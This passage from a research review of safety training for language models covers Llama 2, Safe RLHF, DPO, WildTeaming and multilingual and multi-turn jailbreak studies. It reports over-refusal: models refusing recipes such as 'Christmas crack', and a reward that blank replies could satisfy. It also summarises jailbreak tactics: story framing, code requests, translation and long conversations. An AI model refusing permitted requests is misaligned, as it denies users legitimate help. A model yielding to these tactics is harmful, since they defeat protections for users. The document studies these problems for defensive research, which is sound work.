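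Touvron and colleagues also don't say whether the two versions were otherwise trained for the same amount of time. They describe the safety work as an additional stage, so the version with adversarial prompts may have been trained for longer. A cleaner experiment would replace the adversarial prompts with an equal number of ordinary ones and leave the reward models unchanged. The published comparison is still reasonable evidence that RLHF with adversarial prompts improved the model's worst replies to similar prompts, with little harm to its answers on everyday subjects.

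The Llama 2 paper's example of the improvement covers a much longer stretch of training. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early supervised version wrote a convincing plea from a traveller who had been robbed, while the final RLHF model refused and explained why. The change could therefore have come from almost any part of Meta's safety training.

### From no safety data to 100,000 examples

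Touvron and colleagues next varied the amount of safety data. They trained six models, each on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between 0% and 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose markedly and the lowest scores gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, which they attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data.

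The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, although the Llama 2 paper presents it as a test of safety data in the RLHF stage. Each model started from pretrained Llama 2 and learned to imitate the example replies in two passes through the data. Annotators had written only 27,540 example replies in the entire project, so most of the million replies must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from rejection sampling. The experiment supports the claim that imitating more safe replies makes a model safer. It is weaker evidence about how many adversarial prompts a developer should use in PPO, where the policy learns from rewards for its own replies.

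Touvron and colleagues also published the six models' replies to three prompts. In the first, a user wants "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. In the second, the user asks the model to play a woman who has strong opinions about pizza and considers pineapple an "abomination", and invites her out for a slice. In the third, the user asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The table gives the safety score first and the helpfulness score second.

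| Safety data used | Share of training examples | Roast | Pizza | Dessert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | – | 0.58, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.05, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.92 | 0.47, 0.18 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.18, 0.66 | 0.62, 0.83 | 0.73, 0.14 |
| 25% | 2.7% | 0.91, 0.48 | 0.74, 0.91 | 0.83, 0.11 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.94, 0.41 | 0.44, 0.81 | 0.89, 0.09 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.93, 0.38 | 0.70, 0.04 | 0.92, 0.07 |

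The replies to the roast request changed most between 10% and 25% of the safety data. At 10%, the model compared someone's wrinkles to those of a Shar-Pei. At 25%, it objected to hurtful jokes but offered two mild ones. With more safety data, it offered only advice about humour. Many people would probably choose the reply at 25%, but the replies with more safety data scored slightly higher for safety.

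None of the models recognised the dessert. The model trained without safety data invented a spicy Thai dish, and the one trained with all of the safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan. Both answers are useless, but the first scored 0.53 for safety and the second 0.92. A model can therefore get a higher safety score by treating a harmless question as dangerous, which is a reason not to rely on average safety scores alone. A few chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

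In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) later varied the percentage of their safety prompts used during PPO itself. Safety generally improved as more were used, while needless refusals rose slightly. This partly fills the gap left by Meta's experiment, but the set-up differed. Mu and colleagues selected prompts with an automated moderation model, and their reward included a language model's judgements of whether each reply followed written rules.

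The Llama 2 researchers also used the safety reward model's judgements in the evaluation. They kept the test prompts separate from the training prompts, but acknowledged that the same errors could affect both the reward and the results. People also checked the main results, so these are more convincing than the experiment on the share of prompts.

### Recipes for Christmas crack

Touvron and colleagues suspected from conversations with Llama 2 that more safety training made it too cautious with some questions, even though its average helpfulness had not fallen. They trained a classifier to recognise refusals and used it to count false refusals, where the model declined a legitimate request because of irrelevant safety concerns. They did not count refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities, such as joining a video call.

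| Test prompts | Lowest false refusal rate | Highest false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary helpfulness prompts | 0.006% (1 refusal) | 0.05% (8 refusals) |
| 210 borderline prompts | 15% | 27% |

On both sets, the refusal rate rose with the amount of safety data. On ordinary prompts, the highest rate was about one refusal in 2,000, which helps explain why the average helpfulness score hardly changed. If each refusal lowered a response's score by 0.9 points, the average would fall by less than 0.0005.

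On borderline prompts, which look unsafe but are harmless, the highest refusal rate was about 57 out of 210. Touvron and colleagues noticed that the model had trouble with words that often occur in unsafe text. When a user asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet snack, the model refused on the grounds that it could not explain how to make an illegal drug. When another user wanted to make "a bomb drink for everyone" at a party, the model replied that a bomb drink was illegal and potentially dangerous.

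Meta chose these prompts to be difficult, so 27% is not an estimate of how often users would meet a false refusal. It is better evidence that the model can misjudge a harmless request that shares words with a harmful one. With only 210 prompts, Meta could not say much about which subjects or phrasings caused the most false refusals. For later models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes more than 4,000 adversarial and borderline prompts for each capability or language.

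An outside test found an even higher rate. In *XSTest* (2023), one version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. In one group of 25 prompts, Llama 2 fully refused 24 and partly refused the other. A second version of Llama 2 refused less often. The prompts are again deliberately difficult, and the rate also depends on the instructions given to the model. In the same test, a Mistral model refused more often when given a protective instruction. XSTest confirms that Llama 2 could be much too cautious, but doesn't show how much of the problem came from reusing adversarial prompts.

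The combined reward could have contributed to false refusals. Tagging prompts helps avoid rewarding unsafe replies, but tagging a harmless prompt by mistake removes the penalty for useless ones. Suppose Meta had used the pizza invitation in policy optimisation and tagged it because of the word "abomination". The cheerful reply from the model with 25% of the safety data would earn its safety score of 0.74, and the refusal from the model with all of it would earn 0.70, so training would barely favour the cheerful reply. Without the tag, the rewards would be 0.91 and 0.04, and training would strongly favour it. For the dessert question, tagging would give the refusal a much higher reward than the helpful reply.

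Mu and colleagues saw a similar problem with human safety labels. In their human evaluation, a policy trained without safety data gave unsafe replies about 6% of the time and wrongly refused about 2% of safe requests. Adding human safety data reduced unsafe replies to zero in that test but raised false refusals to about 15%, even though the safety data made up only about 1% of the comparisons used to train the reward model.

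A model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts but complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. These models differ in many ways, so the result doesn't contradict Meta's finding that adding safety data to one model increased its false refusals. But it suggests that other training choices can matter as much as the amount of safety data. Later developers also trained models on borderline prompts to discourage needless refusals.

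### Four times as long to find an attack

Meta also had people attack successive versions of the model. More than 350 people took part, including employees, contractors and outside specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. They received definitions of the risk categories and a few examples, and worked in teams that each focused on a category or an attack vector.

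Their conversations revealed tactics that Meta could use in later training. Early models that refused to answer a direct question could still produce unsafe material when asked for a song, story or poem. Hiding a harmful request in positive, empowering language also worked. Some early models said a subject was inappropriate and then explained it anyway, but the latest models no longer did this.

Touvron and colleagues measured how many successful adversarial prompts each person created per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. This is more convincing evidence of improvement than a higher reward score because people wrote new attacks against each version, as in Redwood's tests.

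The fourfold improvement also gives little evidence about which part of the training helped. Between rounds, Meta added the new attacks to its supervised training and reward model data, and made other refinements to the model. The improvement could have come from reusing prompts in RLHF, better example replies, a better reward model, or a combination of these. The attackers may also have changed from round to round, or run out of new ideas. Touvron and colleagues describe no control like the random, blind assignment that Ziegler and colleagues used. The figures support the view that Meta's whole process made the 7B model harder for its testers to break, but the improvement can't be credited to reuse alone.

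Meta also retested the attacks that had worked in the previous round. New versions resisted 90% of them on average. This suggests Meta had fixed most of the known problems, but old attacks are a weaker test than new ones, because Meta had trained on data from the earlier rounds.

### People judge the finished models

For its final safety evaluation, Meta collected 1,351 single messages and 623 longer conversations, all adversarial. Three people rated each reply from 1, for a severe safety violation, to 5, for a safe and very helpful answer. A reply counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or a 2. They agreed closely on the Llama 2 replies, averaging 0.92 on Gwet's AC2, where 1 is perfect agreement.

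The Llama 2 chat models had violation rates similar to or lower than those of the other models tested, which included ChatGPT and the open models Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. Violation rates alone can be misleading, however. Falcon's rate looked similar to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but its average rating on the full scale was much lower. Falcon tended to answer in one or two sentences, which left less room for unsafe content but also made its replies less useful.

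The models produced more violations in longer conversations, although Llama 2 did comparatively well in them. Its violations were relatively more common in the unqualified advice category, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". Annotators had written prompts in this category since Meta drew up its guidelines, so training on prompts about a harm did not guarantee that the model would handle it as well as other harms.

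These ratings avoid the circularity of using the safety reward model both to train Llama 2 and to evaluate it. They still depend on Meta's view of safety, because Meta collected the prompts according to its own risk categories and wrote the standards for rating the replies. Touvron and colleagues warn that those standards probably favour Llama 2. A model trained to explain risks and add disclaimers has an advantage when raters look for both. The evaluation also didn't include a version of Llama 2 trained without adversarial prompts in RLHF, so it can show that the finished models were fairly safe by Meta's standards, but not how much reusing the prompts contributed.

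## 2023 to 2025: Repeated rounds, and the mix of harmful, borderline and harmless prompts

Meta trained Llama 2 in rounds but didn't report how many adversarial prompts went into each one. Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, did report this for a smaller project the same year. They started with Alpaca-7B, an open chat model whose replies to their test prompts were harmful about half the time, and trained it three times in succession to produce Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round had its own set of roughly 5,000 prompts, which they used both for comparisons and for PPO.

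The prompts fell into four groups. "Solved" here presumably means that the latest model already answered a prompt safely.

| Prompts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to safety | 1,448 (27%) | 1,480 (30%) | 1,501 (27%) |
| Safety-related, solved | 379 (7%) | 1,449 (30%) | 2,471 (45%) |
| Safety-related, unsolved | 3,491 (66%) | 1,500 (31%) | 942 (17%) |
| New adversarial prompts | 0 | 464 (9%) | 636 (11%) |

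The first round relied on published collections of prompts, including attacks written by Anthropic's crowdworkers. The model soon learned to handle most of these. Before the second and third rounds, members of the research team, rather than paid annotators, attacked the newest model and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the published collections had missed.

Most of their successful attacks exploited the model's tendency to follow instructions. Beaver-v1 refused to judge officials by race when asked directly, but wrote a Python program that did. Beaver-v2 rejected the idea that restricting education was beneficial, but listed several advantages when asked to explain them. Another kind of failure combined refusal with harmful advice. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 refused to answer, then recommended a small concealed knife, then refused again.

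The old prompts were also becoming less informative. In the first round, both replies were unsafe in 44% of the pairs that crowdworkers compared, and only one was unsafe in another 15%. By the third round, those shares had fallen to 6% and 11%, and both replies were safe in the remaining 83%. A cost model learns little about danger from two safe replies, so new attacks on the latest model were a way to keep finding unsafe replies.

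### A safety weight that changes during training

Dai and colleagues paired their cost model with a separate reward model for helpfulness. When crowdworkers answered separate questions about helpfulness and safety, they agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when a single question covered both.

Policy optimisation then tries to make the average reward as high as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit. To do this, it scores each reply by

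reward − λ · cost

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on safety. The multiplier changes during training according to this rule:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more; when it is below, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The constant α sets how fast λ changes.

The second round started with λ = 0.5, α = 0.04 and a limit of −3. If the policy's average cost is −1, two points above the limit, the logarithm of λ rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04, so λ becomes 0.52. If the average stays at −1, λ reaches 0.62 after five updates. In reply to a request for help with a burglary, a full guide might have a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, while a refusal that suggests calling a locksmith might have a reward of 1 and a cost of −2.

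| λ | Score for the guide | Score for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.62 | 2.14 | 2.24 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Training favours the guide at first but favours the refusal five updates later, although the reward and cost models have not changed. If the average cost then drops to −4, λ begins to fall again.

The alternative is to choose a fixed weight by hand. Dai and colleagues tried seven, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest two and the highest three improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the changing weight, with GPT-4 as the judge.

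This method needs costs to have a meaningful zero, which the safe and unsafe labels provide. When the researchers trained a cost model on first-round comparisons alone, it predicted 69.5% of the crowdworkers' choices but only 55.4% of their safety labels. Adding the labels to the training raised those figures to 74.5% and 95.6%.

The limit applies to the average cost, however, so a model can meet it while still giving some dangerous replies. If nine replies have a cost of −5 each and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −3.5, which is below a limit of −3. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every reply, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. Using the average also makes the mix of prompts more important. Adding prompts about gardening to the training set will usually lower the average cost, which lowers λ and so reduces the penalty for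 a harmful reply to an adversarial prompt.

### From 53% to 2.45%

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Dai and colleagues give exact rates only for these two models. Scores from a cost model trained on data from all three rounds suggest that most of the safety improvement came in the first two, while the third mainly made the replies more helpful. When people compared the models' replies directly, Beaver-v3's Elo lead over Alpaca-7B corresponded to an expected win rate of about 80% on harmlessness and 89% on helpfulness.

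The researchers credit the new adversarial prompts with helping to make the later models safer. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the prompts' effect from that of the other changes. The second round also included new comparisons, a retrained cost model, three more passes of policy training and a stricter limit on average cost, lowered from 0 to −3. The stricter limit would have pushed the model toward safer replies even without new prompts. A second copy of Beaver-v2, trained in the same way but without the 464 prompts, would have shown how much they contributed.

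The test prompts also included 10% of the new adversarial prompts from each attack phase, which the researchers had written in the same sessions as the training prompts. The rest came from public collections and from prompts designed to cover 14 categories of harm. The low final rate is good evidence that three rounds of this process worked on familiar kinds of attack, but weaker evidence that Beaver-v3 would resist new kinds.

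### Two open collections

The same group published data for this kind of training. *BeaverTails* (2023) contains about 334,000 question-and-answer pairs, which crowdworkers labelled for 14 kinds of harm, and about 362,000 comparisons between answers. Its prompts all came from the internet, according to *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the group's later collection.

Language models wrote at least 77.6% of the prompts in the newer collection. Researchers gave the models guidelines and examples for each kind of harm, and asked for prompts at three levels of severity. The collection has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 comparisons. Twenty-eight full-time annotators worked with an AI system to label it, using 19 categories of harm. When mapped by meaning, the prompts are more widely spread than those in BeaverTails.

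The researchers compared the collections by training three generations of Alpaca on each and measuring how often each trained model gave a less harmful reply than its starting version.

| Starting model | Trained on BeaverTails | Trained on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 83.7% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 63.8% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 77.1% | 92.5% |

PKU-SafeRLHF, the newer dataset, did better every time, but this may be due more to where its replies came from than to its broader coverage. Its replies came from all three Alpaca models, while those in BeaverTails came only from Alpaca 1. PKU-SafeRLHF's lead is only 2.8 points for Alpaca 1 and much larger for the other two, as one would expect if a reward or cost model works best on replies like those it trained on.

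### A challenge to the cost and the multiplier

In 2025, Pandit and colleagues proposed replacing both the cost model and the changing weight. As well as arguing that the original cost model reacted to alarming words, they objected that a multiplier which rises and falls makes training unstable and can't promise safety on any particular prompt. Their policy maximises

average reward − λ · max(0, average cost − limit)

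with λ fixed. The penalty is zero while the average cost is within the limit and applies in full as soon as it isn't. They prove that the best possible policy under this rule will exceed the limit by no more than a chosen amount ε, provided λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. If rewards can reach 10 and the developer will tolerate an excess of 0.1, λ has to be at least 100.

The method's guarantee is weaker than the word "certifiable" in its name implies. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible policy, and in practice Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by trial, without using the largest reward. They also limit only the average cost, so the dangerous reply among nine safe ones would still pass.

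Their criticism of the original cost model is better supported. They trained their own cost model on 2,500 labelled replies, including harmless ones that contained sensitive terms such as "ethical hacking". They then used both models to classify 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF model. The new model classified 786 as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 714 of them. The original classified only 94 as safe, and reviewers agreed on 86. At least 714 of the replies were therefore safe, and the original model classified at most about one in eight of those correctly.

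That is hard to reconcile with the 84% to 96% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured on their own safety labels. The new prompts may be much harder for their cost model, or the two groups may have used different cutoffs between safe and unsafe scores.

On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as a harmless one, the new cost model judged 106 of the new policy's replies safe, compared with 22 of the Safe RLHF model's. But the same cost model had also supplied the training signal for the new policy. When people compared the two policies on 1,172 prompts, the new one's win rate, counting ties as half, was 59.5% for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness. The new policy was better, but by much less than the jailbreak scores suggest. Both the cost model and the penalty had changed, so the results can't show that the multiplier was at fault.

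### Borderline prompts as partners

Meta found with Llama 2 that safety training could make a model refuse a recipe because of one word. For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta collected borderline prompts that closely resembled its adversarial ones and trained the model to answer them helpfully. For instance, a developer might pair "How can I poison my neighbour's dog?" with "Which foods are poisonous to dogs?" A model that refuses every prompt about poison will wrongly refuse the second, so training on both pushes it to respond based on what the user wants.

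Increasing the proportion of safety data relative to helpfulness data lowered the rate of violations but raised the rate of false refusals, and the best balance depended on the model's size. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to be about as safe. The larger model was better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones, so it could keep violations low with fewer false refusals.

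Meta ran these experiments on its own models with its own tests. They support adjusting the mix for each model, but they don't isolate the benefit of pairing a borderline prompt with an adversarial one instead of using any other harmless prompt. Meta also used language models to write attacks, so its annotators wrote only part of the adversarial data.

### Reuse without fresh replies

Llama 3 also changed what it means to reuse a prompt. Instead of PPO, Meta used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains the policy on stored comparisons. The policy doesn't write new replies during training, and no separate reward model scores them. For each stored pair, the loss is

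loss = −log σ(β · [change in chosen reply − change in rejected reply])

The "change" in a reply is the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the policy than under the starting model. At the start, the change is zero for both the chosen and the rejected reply, and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, if the chosen reply becomes twenty times as probable and the rejected one a twentieth as probable, the changes are about +3 and −3, and the loss is 0.44. This is the reward model's loss from ordinary RLHF, with the change in place of the score.

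With PPO, a developer can discard the old replies and reuse the prompt alone. DPO trains the policy directly on an annotator's choice between two replies, so it needs the replies and the choice as well as the prompt. This combines the prompt's two uses, training the reward model and training the policy, into a single stage.

In the retired burglar example, DPO would make the prison story more probable relative to the working instructions. But if the policy now tends to explain the lock and leave out the last step, nobody has compared that new reply with another, so DPO corrects it only if training on the stored pair generalizes to it. PPO would generate the new reply and score it, though the score might be wrong. Pairs with two unsafe replies are also a problem because they give the policy no safe reply to learn from.

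Meta reduced the mismatch by running several rounds and relying mainly on the newest comparisons, which came from the best models of earlier rounds. It also included adversarial and borderline prompts in the DPO data, and found that safety training worked especially well when the two replies in a pair were very different.

### Training on harmful prompts alone

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports the most direct experiments on the mix of prompts. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to reason before answering. They first had it imitate about 3,600 examples of reasoning about harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning on a fixed total of 2,000 prompts.

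The harmful prompts came from public collections and automated attacks on the model, and an automated moderation tool supplied the safety reward. The results therefore apply to the mix of prompts in reinforcement learning generally, but they can't show whether prompts written by human annotators work better than others, or how a safety reward model trained on human comparisons would behave.

In early runs, the researchers used only harmful prompts. A reply earned the full reward of 1 if the moderation tool's highest harm score for it was below 0.1. If a prompt asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, a refusal would earn the full reward, but so would a blank reply or an irrelevant remark that cocktails are sweet. The reward quickly reached its maximum and the replies became much shorter. The model stopped reasoning and began to refuse harmless requests as well.

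The saturated reward also leaves the model little to learn from. The training algorithm, GRPO, generated eight replies to each prompt and compared each reply's reward with the group's average. If all eight earn 1, each matches the average, and the update contains no information about which was more thoughtful or useful.

The researchers then added harmless prompts and scored the replies to them with a general reward model for helpfulness, so a blank reply no longer got a high reward on every prompt. Half of the added prompts were ordinary requests, and the rest were borderline, such as a request for help setting up a parody account that nobody would mistake for the real person.

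They tested five mixes, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the prompts were harmful. They measured safety as the share of attacks the model resisted, averaged over four automated attacks on 400 harmful requests. They measured compliance on XSTest's safe prompts, which came from a different source than the borderline prompts used in training. As the harmful share increased, the model became safer, refused more and reasoned less.

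Because the total stayed at 2,000 prompts, adding harmful prompts meant removing ordinary and borderline ones. The 50% mix had 1,000 harmful, 500 ordinary and 500 borderline prompts, while the 90% mix had 1,800 harmful, 100 ordinary and 100 borderline. The additional refusals might come from seeing more harmful prompts, or from having too few harmless ones to discourage refusal. A developer with a large budget would want to know which, since adding harmless prompts is usually easier than giving up adversarial ones.

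Other experiments changed one ingredient at a time:

- Leaving out the borderline prompts increased refusals without making the model noticeably safer. Including them helped the mixes with 50%, 70% and 90% harmful prompts.
- Scoring replies to harmful prompts with the general reward model, instead of adding harmless prompts, gave almost the same trade-off between safety and compliance. Combining this with a 50% mix gave an equivalent one.
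- Imitating the initial examples for six passes at a learning rate of 0.0001, instead of three passes at 0.00003, left the model less varied in its replies and narrowed the range of trade-offs it could reach afterward.

The second of these weakens the case that harmless prompts are the only remedy. The collapse came from a reward that any empty answer could satisfy, and a better reward for the harmful prompts fixed it about as well as mixing in harmless prompts did. The advantage of mixing was that developers had more models to choose from, including safer ones for those willing to accept more refusals.

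To test whether fresh replies matter, the researchers also trained copies of the model by imitation or by a version of DPO, using the same prompts and about the same amount of computing. For DPO, they ranked eight stored replies to each prompt and formed four pairs. Changing the share of harmful prompts made little difference to the safety of these copies, but it clearly affected the models trained by reinforcement learning. Those models also had better trade-offs. In one attack, a second language model repeatedly rewrote a harmful request to try to make it work. With an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the reinforcement learning model resisted 94.5% of these attacks when it finished its reasoning properly, compared with 73.0% for the imitation model.

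This is good evidence that the same prompts can be more useful when the policy writes its own replies, at least for a model this small. The DPO result is harder to apply to Llama 3, because Meta collected new pairs from its latest models between rounds, while this experiment used one stored set throughout.

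## 2023 to 2025: Attacks the annotators had not written

A language model can answer many kinds of prompts that its safety data doesn't include. Suppose annotators write every adversarial prompt in English, but the model was also pretrained on Swahili text. It can give a useful answer to a Swahili question about burglary, although nobody has compared two replies to such a question. Whether it refuses depends on how closely it associates the question with the English ones in its safety data.

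*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this as mismatched generalisation, an idea it credits to Wei and colleagues (2023). A model's general abilities come from a huge range of text and carry over well to new inputs. Safety training uses much less data, so the model may learn only the patterns in that data. Wei and colleagues distinguish this from competing objectives, where a prompt appeals so strongly to the model's helpfulness training that it overrides the safety training. A developer might fix competing objectives by giving the safety score more weight, but that won't help with mismatched generalisation if the reward model also fails to recognise the danger in an unfamiliar prompt.

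Safe behaviour may also be harder to carry over to new tasks than other behaviour. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports experiments in which models imitated either a safe or an unsafe teacher. They learned the training tasks about equally well from both, but the safe teacher's behaviour carried over to new tasks considerably less well. The tasks were flying a simulated drone and managing customer records, so the result is only suggestive for chatbots.

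### Attacks taken from real conversations

Ordinary users also attack chatbots, without being paid or instructed to. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere searched two public collections of chat logs for such attacks for *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). They took prompts from single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, sent them to a model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful reply. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to label the tactics in the rest and propose new ones, such as hiding a harmful request in humour. After merging tactics with similar definitions, they had 5,688.

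GPT-4 also labelled samples from earlier collections.

| Source | Prompts | Distinct tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.26 |
| Anthropic's published safety data | 500 | 66 | 1.77 |
| Safe RLHF data | 500 | 84 | 2.07 |

A larger sample will contain more distinct tactics, so only the last column allows a fair comparison. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the researchers kept only user prompts that had worked on a model and describe no such filter for the other two samples. Their starting list of tactics also came from the users' prompts, which may have made GPT-4 better at spotting those tactics. But a threefold difference is large, and it is consistent with the absence of role play from Anthropic's data.

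The researchers then built a training set of about 262,000 prompts with replies, using language models rather than people to write the prompts. GPT-4 wrote plain harmful requests, and language models disguised each one with two to seven of the users' tactics. The set also includes borderline prompts, which are either plain questions that only sound dangerous or harmless requests in elaborate disguise.

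To test the effect of each part of the set, the researchers trained versions of Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different parts of it. The first three columns show the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last shows the share of harmless disguised requests that the model refused.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | New disguised attacks, made the same way | "Do Anything Now" templates | Harmless requests refused |
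|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Both harmful kinds | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Plain, harmful and borderline | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised, harmful and borderline | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| All four | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain requests gave the model little protection against disguised ones, and after training on disguised requests it still failed on many plain ones. The two versions trained on disguised harmful requests but not on borderline prompts refused more than half of the harmless disguised requests.

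The third column of results is the best test of robustness, because people wrote those templates separately from the training set, though similar ones may well have appeared in the chat logs. Against them, the model trained on all four kinds failed 14.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for attacks made in the same way as its training data. Adding borderline prompts also reduced failures on the templates, from 36.7% to 14.0%, which is surprising for data meant to discourage refusal. Perhaps a model trained only on disguised harmful prompts learns to refuse that style of writing, which doesn't help against another style. If harmless prompts share the style, the model has to distinguish prompts by what they request. The versions with borderline prompts may also have had more training examples in total.

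With 150,000 general examples, 2,000 safety examples helped noticeably, but getting more than 95% of responses right took up to 60,000 safety examples.

These models were all trained with supervised learning to imitate replies that GPT-3.5 had written. No reward model was used, so the results bear on RLHF only indirectly. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, the mix of prompts affected imitation and reinforcement learning quite differently. Data collected for RLHF can also be unsuitable for imitation. When the researchers who used the GPT-3.5 replies trained a model to imitate the preferred replies in public RLHF data, including Anthropic's, it complied with 66.0% of plain harmful requests, more than the model with no safety data. They suspect this is because a preferred reply only had to be better than the alternative and could still be a terrible example to copy.

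### Longer conversations

Most of Anthropic's crowdworkers stopped after one to four turns, and many standard tests use a single message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, asked experienced red teamers to hold longer conversations with four specially defended versions of Llama 3 8B. They tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests, with up to 30 minutes for each attempt. Up to three people tried each request, and reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes.

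For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-turn attacks on three of the models and counted a request as answered if any of the six worked. People's success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. Against the fourth model, people succeeded 70.4% of the time. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, though Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly.

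The automated attacks lacked both human ingenuity and extra turns, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn, but nobody tested the same people limited to a single message. The gap is therefore good evidence that the usual tests were too easy, but weaker evidence about the effect of conversation length.

Tests from 2026 still find models less safe over several turns than on a single message. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical conversations in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports success rates up to 44.8% higher when a harmful request unfolds over six turns. That figure comes from the five categories with the lowest single-turn success rates, and since some of those rates were probably low by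 chance, it may exaggerate the effect. Rankings from single-turn tests can also be wrong for conversations. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), one model came sixth on single messages and first on conversations, while another fell from third to eighth.

Training on long conversations seems to help. According to *X-Teaming* (2025), models trained on 14,000 synthetic attack conversations resisted multi-turn attacks 28.3% better than models trained on an earlier, much smaller collection, and they stayed safe on single messages.

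### Other languages

In 2023, translation alone could get unsafe prompts past a leading model's safety training. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Translation raised the success rate from under 1% to 79%.

One remedy is to translate the safety data as well. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) translated Anthropic's comparisons into several languages, trained one reward model on all of them, and ran PPO on translated prompts. They then measured how often the model's relevant replies to harmful prompts were harmful.

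| Version of Llama 2 7B | Five high-resource languages | Five low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Imitating translated replies | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Imitation, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Every method helped less in the low-resource languages, where the RLHF version was hardly better than the untrained model. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of pretraining text, since a model that handles a language poorly can't learn much from comparisons in it. But their RLHF stage was weak in every language. It started from the imitation model and made it more harmful, so the experiment gives little evidence of what well-run RLHF could achieve. Machine translation may also have made the safe and unsafe replies harder to tell apart. *MPO* (2025) reports a similar problem with 100 translated examples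 from PKU-SafeRLHF, where the reward gap between safe and unsafe replies was smaller in lower-resource languages.

The gap has since nearly closed for many leading models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran a 2023-era multilingual test on 13 models, most of them released in 2025 or later. On average, 24.5% of replies were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed almost no difference, but the gap was 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the older Llama 3.1 8B. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which scores models from 0 to 1, likewise finds no drop in score for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 and an average drop of 0.03 for twelve other models. These figures slightly understate the effect because they compare the English score with an average over four languages, including English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in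 English and 0.53 overall, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three languages.

Some models are now least safe in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found this in 22 of the 61 model configurations they tested, including every version of Grok, while GPT models were often worst in Swahili or Javanese. To separate the possible causes, they modelled the chance of a safe reply roughly as

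σ(a · [model's safety in the language − prompt's difficulty − language's difficulty − extra difficulty of this prompt in this language])

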